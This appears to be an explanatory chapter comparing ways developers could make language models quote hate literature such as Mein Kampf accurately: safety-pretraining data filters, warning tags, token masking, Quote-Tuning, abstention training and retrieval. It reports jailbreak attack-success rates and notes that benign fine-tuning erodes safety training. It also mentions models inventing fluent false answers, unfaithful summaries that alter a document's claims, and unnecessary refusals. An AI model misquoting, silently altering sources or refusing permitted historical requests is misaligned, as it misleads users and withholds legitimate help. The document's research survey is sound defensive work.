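The most reliable way to get an accurate quotation from *Mein Kampf* is to fetch the passage from a trusted edition when somebody asks for it. This works whether or not the model trained on the book. Developers can also change the training by rewriting hateful text, tagging it or hiding parts of it from the model. In experiments, some of these changes made models safer than deletion did, but they would probably do little to make quotations more accurate, and some could make them less accurate.

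### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with.

| Training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All pages, unfiltered | 38.8% |
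| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten versions of pages that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Safe pages, rewritten pages and refusals | 25.1% |
| Safe pages, rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

The refusals were invented dialogues in which an assistant turns down a harmful request and explains why. The moral lessons made the same points in the form of educational web articles.

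After pretraining, all the models also went through ordinary safety training, after which almost none of the attacks worked on any of them. The researchers then trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, which are harmless, but this undid much of the safety training. The figures in the table were measured after this extra training, so they show how well a model's good behaviour lasts.

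Keeping only the safest pages made the model easier to attack than no filtering did. Maini and colleagues think that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That fits the experiment with 4chan posts, in which some exposure to toxic text made toxicity easier to suppress later. But their "safe" selection was far stricter than any hate filter. It excluded even pages that scored 1, and a page could score 1 for containing the word "damn" or casually mentioning a stressful topic. The result therefore gives little reason to think that removing a few Nazi books would make a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

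Rewriting did not noticeably damage the models' general ability. The average over nine standard tests was 42.8% for the unfiltered model and 42.9% for the model with all the additions. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the score fell from 35.2% to 33.3%. None of the nine tests measured recall of exact wording.

One of the paper's examples suggests how rewriting would change a text's wording. The original page is a caption to a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It gives the place and year, describes the positions of the three victims' bodies, identifies victims as Black, and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old postcard, and the parent explains that lynchings are a painful part of American history, connected to racism. The published part of the conversation doesn't mention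 Duluth, 1920, the number of victims or the souvenir trade. It also describes people hanging from trees, a detail that isn't in the caption and may be false. A model trained on this version would learn that lynching was wrong, but almost nothing about what happened in Duluth.

The rewriting instructions make this kind of loss likely. The rewritten text must suit middle-school pupils, and every sentence must be safe even out of context. An antisemitic sentence by Hitler cannot meet that condition, so a rewriter that follows the instructions has to drop the quotation. The researchers did try to keep the facts, and they abandoned an early version of the instructions because the results often skipped important details.

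*Mein Kampf* would probably not reach the rewriting stage. The scoring guide gives extremist beliefs and conspiracy theories a 4 and hate speech a 5, and the researchers used pages with those scores only to produce refusals and moral lessons. A model trained on many such refusals might well refuse to help the history teacher. In a test with 300 harmless questions about sensitive subjects, the new training did not make models refuse more often, although in the paper's introduction the researchers acknowledge a modest increase in unnecessary refusals.

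### Warning tags

Maini and colleagues also tried leaving unsafe text in the corpus with a warning. They inserted a special marker at random points in each unsafe passage, at a rate of 5% of its length, but not in safe text. The model learns to associate the marker with unsafe content. Models trained this way had an attack success rate of about 8% after the mathematics training. When the researchers introduced the marker only after pretraining, the rate was about 30%.

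Tags are better than rewriting for anyone who wants quotations, because they keep the original words. A 50-token passage would contain two or three tags on average, which might make the passage somewhat harder to memorize.

The researchers designed a search method that uses the warning markers to steer the model away from unsafe text when it answers. At each step, the program calculates how likely each of several possible continuations is to lead to a warning marker. It discards the half most likely to do so and chooses the most probable continuations from the rest.

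If the model is partway through quoting an antisemitic sentence from *Mein Kampf*, the real next word is likely to be in the half that the program throws away. The model would then continue with something milder, still inside the quotation marks. Although it had memorized the correct quotation, it would give the teacher an altered one that makes Hitler sound more moderate than he was. This is a prediction from how the method works, because the researchers didn't test quotations. A developer could avoid the problem by switching the search off for quotations or by making the chatbot refuse.

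### Hiding single words from the model

A filter can also work on tokens rather than whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models while preserving related knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, since their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show truly dangerous abilities. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document, and the researchers treated them in one of two ways:

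- **Masking.** The model reads the marked tokens, but the training program doesn't adjust it to predict them.
- **Removal.** A blank replaces each marked token, so the model never sees the original.

Both methods keep the rest of the document. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole medical documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. In a separate comparison with smaller models, token filtering also did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering did, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

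The researchers then trained the models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The removal model declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining notably more ordinary requests. The masking model declined slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents declined ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

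This looks promising for abstention, because a model that can identify what it was never taught could learn to say so. But Rathi and Radford suspect that the model was only separating tokens it had trained on from tokens it hadn't, and they point out that toxicity is different because the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones. Nearly every word in *Mein Kampf* is likewise common elsewhere, and its title is famous, so a model would have no unfamiliar words to indicate that the text was missing from its training data.

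Before the refusal training, the filtered models often answered health questions with nonsense, but sometimes they gave fluent, false answers. One answer described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model trained on filtered data will make things up in fluent prose, although it is limited to medical facts and to small models that had not yet been trained to abstain.

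If a historian's article quotes two paragraphs of *Mein Kampf*, a document filter might discard the whole article, but a token filter would keep the historian's commentary and mask or remove only the quotations. With masking, the quotations would stay in the model's input, so the model would learn from the historian's explanation of them without learning to produce them. With removal, the model would be trained on the commentary without the passages it explains.

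In either case, the filter would catch the famous lines that remain in other documents when a developer deletes only the book. The model would retain more information about *Mein Kampf* than after document filtering but less of its wording, which is the combination most likely to produce invented quotations. The filter would also miss some words. The medical classifier disagreed with the researchers' reference labels on about 11% of tokens, or five or six in a 50-token quotation, and hateful prose is probably harder to label than medical text.

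Rathi and Radford excluded the blanks from training, so their models never learned to write one. A developer could instead replace each hidden passage with a note that a quotation is missing and train the model on the note. The model might then produce a similar note when somebody asks for the passage. It could also learn to write the note in place of quotations it does know, so this would need testing.

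Masking has a clearer benefit for content moderators. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) applied it to toxic text. The masked model became good at recognising toxicity but still wrote little toxic text, while a model that had seen no toxic text was the worst at recognising it. A model can recognise a hateful post without being able to recite it, so masking is a drawback for moderators only if they need the exact words of a manifesto.

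### Keeping the annotated edition

A developer could remove unannotated copies of *Mein Kampf* and keep an annotated one, such as the German critical edition, so that the model trains on Hitler's text and the historians' rebuttal together. Companies rarely publish the titles they keep or remove, so it is hard to tell whether any developer has tried this. The pipeline that Arnett and colleagues built for old public-domain text takes a similar approach by keeping moderately toxic passages under a content warning, though a one-sentence warning contains far less information than a historian's notes.

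An ordinary toxicity filter would not keep the critical edition while removing the bare copy. The edition contains every hateful sentence in the copy, so a filter that scores a book by its worst passage would remove both. Someone would have to add the edition to a list of exceptions by hand, which is practical for a few dozen famous works but not for everything in the Nazi press. The edition's notes are also recent and under copyright, so the developer would probably need a licence.

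The *Hubble* experiment suggests that one copy would rarely be enough for exact recall. But a developer can choose one edition and repeat it as often as necessary, and each repetition will strengthen the model's recall of the same wording. That would avoid the mixing of translations that makes recall of *Mein Kampf* unreliable in English. The teacher's pupils would still need a translation, and training on a German edition doesn't teach the model the exact words of one.

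The plan protects very little against misuse. A model that has memorized an annotated page can recite Hitler's words without the notes, and a user can ask it to do so. The notes might help the model explain the passage, which is a good reason to keep them in the corpus, but that reason applies equally to a historian's book that quotes much less of Hitler.

### Training a model to quote more

Developers can try to make more use of what a model has already memorized. The simplest method is "According to" prompting, in which the user tells the model to answer only with information attributable to a source such as Wikipedia. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) compares this with its own method, Quote-Tuning.

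In Quote-Tuning, the model writes several answers to each question, and a program measures how much of each answer appears word for word in Wikipedia. The researchers then use direct preference optimization to train the model towards the answers with more matching text. They measured the share of 25-character strings in an answer that also appear in Wikipedia:

| Llama 2 7B Chat, answering questions | Matching text |
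|---|---|
| No change | 34.9% |
| "According to" prompting | 36.2% |
| Choosing the best of 32 answers | 50.4% |
| Quote-Tuning | 54.5% |

When the ordinary Llama 2 7B model continued Wikipedia passages, Quote-Tuning raised the share from 25.7% to 59.2%. It also made the chat model somewhat more truthful, raising the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 46.6% to 51.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When asked who had won American basketball's most valuable player award most often, the original model answered LeBron James. After Quote-Tuning, it correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, partly in Wikipedia's words.

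None of this shows that the model can produce a particular passage on request. The researchers acknowledge that an answer made up of many short phrases can score as well as one long quotation, because twenty-five characters is about five words. The method also can't recover wording that the model never memorized.

Quote-Tuning would be a strange method to use with *Mein Kampf* because it rewards a model for putting the source's phrases into its answers to all kinds of questions. The model could end up using Hitler's words to answer a question about basketball. The researchers advise using only trusted, low-risk sources.

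### Training a model to admit it doesn't know

If a model doesn't have the wording, the next best answer is "I don't know". *TIAR* (2026) describes the main ways to train a model to say this. Developers can fine-tune it on examples in which "I don't know" is the right answer, or on pairs of answers in which abstaining is the better one. Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and a program rewards the good ones.

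*KARL* (2026) takes the last approach. The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 19,200 questions that people had typed into Google. They report that the models learned to abstain on questions they couldn't answer without losing the ability to answer the others, and that this carried over to other sets of questions. This balance is hard to keep because a model gets so many questions wrong early in training that it can fall into what the researchers call an "abstention trap", where declining to answer looks like the best policy for almost every question.

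Quotations ought to suit this training better than most subjects, because a program can mark them without human judgement. A developer could ask the model for a few thousand passages from well-known books, compare each answer with the printed text, and score exact quotations and honest abstentions above misquotations. The model would receive only these scores, so this stage would not require training it on the text of *Mein Kampf*. The developer would hope that the model learns a general habit of checking whether it has memorised a passage, and applies it to books that were not in the exercise. *KARL* tested factual questions, and it is unclear whether the habit would extend to long passages of prose.

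Abstention training is probably the most useful addition for a developer who has already filtered the corpus, because it directly discourages the chatbot from inventing wording it doesn't know, which is the step that causes the harm. The chatbot should also make clear that it doesn't know the wording and isn't withholding it.

### Fetching the passage from an edition

Retrieval means fetching a document and giving it to the model when the model answers. GopherCite, an early example from DeepMind in 2022, searched the web and supported its answers with word-for-word quotations from the pages it found. Even the filtered biology models could answer questions from text the researchers supplied, so retrieval doesn't require the model to have seen the text in pretraining.

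Retrieval can also make one kind of error impossible. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that a system that fetches documents from a fixed collection can't invent their web addresses. Commercial chatbots with live search may still invent addresses, because the model can write them from memory.

For the teacher's request, a careful system could work like this:

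1. A search program looks through a trusted edition of *Mein Kampf* for passages about the *Protocols*.
2. The model reads the results and picks the passage that fits her question.
3. The model returns only the number of the sentence, and ordinary software copies the sentence into the answer with the edition, chapter and page.
4. If the model writes any other quotation, the software searches the edition for those exact words and removes the quotation marks when it finds no match.

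The model should not type out a sentence even when it is right in front of it, because models make a surprising number of copying errors. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models long documents and asked them to reproduce particular parts exactly. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, copied 77% of passages from scientific articles correctly but only 16% of contract clauses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model in the test, copied 56% of the clauses correctly.

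The models sometimes replaced a word or character mid-passage with a plausible alternative, and sometimes stopped too early or continued past the end. The contract task was harder than plain copying because the model also had to find the right clauses and put them into a structured format.

Most of these errors can be fixed. Researchers built a small add-on that detects when a model is copying, proposes the next stretch of the source and checks it token by token. Averaged over three small models and four kinds of text, it raised exact copying from 52% to 70%. Fine-tuning the models on copying tasks raised it to 91%, and combining the two raised it to 95%, which still left one passage in twenty wrong. Ordinary software that copies a sentence by its number makes no such errors.

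Models do much better with short quotations they choose themselves. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 medical questions, supplied sections of four clinical guidelines, and told the models to support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program then searched for each quotation in the section the model had cited. It found more than 94% of the quotations for 11 of the 14 models, including all or nearly all of those from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 66.2% of those from GPT-4.1 mini.

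The program in that test ignored differences in capitalization and formatting, and it accepted an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. Ignoring those differences is sensible for a historian too, but an ellipsis needs more care because it can replace a "not" or the half of a sentence that names Hitler's target. A checker for hate literature should show the reader the omitted words.

An accurate quotation can still fail to support the claim it accompanies. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the sections the model had read, and another model that searched those sections found full support for 85.1% of the claims. A chatbot could quote the "big lie" sentence accurately but wrongly present it as Hitler's own method, and a string match would not detect the error.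 Printing the whole paragraph that contains the sentence would let the teacher catch it.

String matching can also show that a sentence isn't in a book. If the teacher pastes in "What luck for rulers that men do not think", a program can quickly search all of *Mein Kampf* and find no match. But the program needs every common translation on file, or it will reject genuine quotations from the missing ones.

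### The edition has to be right

A retrieval system can only be accurate if the texts it stores are accurate. In *QUILL*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to insert a fitting quotation into a piece of writing. 79% of GPT-4o's quotations were genuine, and 23% matched the author or source that the surrounding text called for. When the system instead retrieved quotations from a collection of 32,022, both figures rose to 100%.

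That perfect score means only that the quotations came from the store. The researchers collected the English ones from BrainyQuote, AZQuotes and Goodreads, and checked a sample of 100 with search engines, and 99 passed. The saying about big lies falsely attributed to Goebbels is so widespread online that it could easily pass a check like that. A store of hate literature should contain complete editions with page numbers, rather than sentences already taken out of context.

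Making a digital edition brings its own risks, because some models that read page images "correct" the text as they transcribe it. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested this with pages that contained deliberate errors. Telling the model to transcribe everything exactly as printed cut the additional mistakes by roughly 30% to 50%. For one model, the instruction also raised the error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66% of words, or from about one wrong word to two on a 300-word page. A model might also "correct" archaic spellings and the *Protocols*' many textual variants, so somebody has to proofread the result against the printed book.

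A model may also change what a document claims without saying so, a behaviour that *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies. In one of the paper's examples, the document claims that 2 + 2 = 5, and the summary reports that a study confirmed 2 + 2 = 4. Nearly every page of the *Protocols* contains false claims, so a chatbot that summarised a page this way would hide what the forgery alleges. It would do better to report the claims accurately and note separately that they are false.

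Retrieval requires access to the text, but not necessarily to the internet. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) suggests that scholars could search archival collections with a fairly small model on their own computers. A school or a memorial museum could do the same with a few editions. Someone who uses a downloaded model without a collection to search gets none of these benefits and depends on what the model has memorized, or on whether it abstains from answering.

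Even after the system finds the right page and checks every word, the chatbot may decline to print the passage because its developer has forbidden Nazi propaganda. Such a policy refusal would do less harm if the chatbot explained that it had found the passage and gave the edition and page number. The teacher could then look it up without the chatbot printing anything hateful.

### Comparing the options

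Nobody has tested these methods side by side on hate literature. The entries below are judgements from the experiments above.

| Option | Accuracy of quotations | Protection against misuse | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons | Poor, because the original wording is lost | Good in small models | High, with 100 billion tokens of new text in the experiment |
| Warning tags | Possibly good, unless the system steers away from tagged text | Very good in small models | Moderate, since a classifier must score the corpus |
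| Hiding tokens | Poor, even for famous lines | Strong for medicine, promising for toxic text | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Keeping an annotated edition | Better for one wording, if the developer repeats it enough | Very little | Low, apart from a licence |
| Quote-Tuning | Unproven for requested passages | None | Moderate |
| Training to abstain | Fewer false quotations, but no more correct ones | None | Moderate |
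| Retrieval with a string match | The best of these | Depends on which texts are in the store and who may use it | Low to build, with a small cost for every answer |

The methods that protect best against misuse tend to be poor for quotation, and vice versa, which is a reason to combine them. A developer can filter the corpus to influence how the model behaves and still supply the exact wording from a separate store. The store is much easier to control than a trained model. The developer can include *Mein Kampf*, leave out the Christchurch manifesto, and remove a text the same day if a court orders it.

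A separate store also lets a company give different users different access. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and reserve the full one for trusted users. To control quotations, it would be enough to restrict access to the store. A content moderator or a licensed researcher could search the manifesto, and everyone else would use the same model without access to it.
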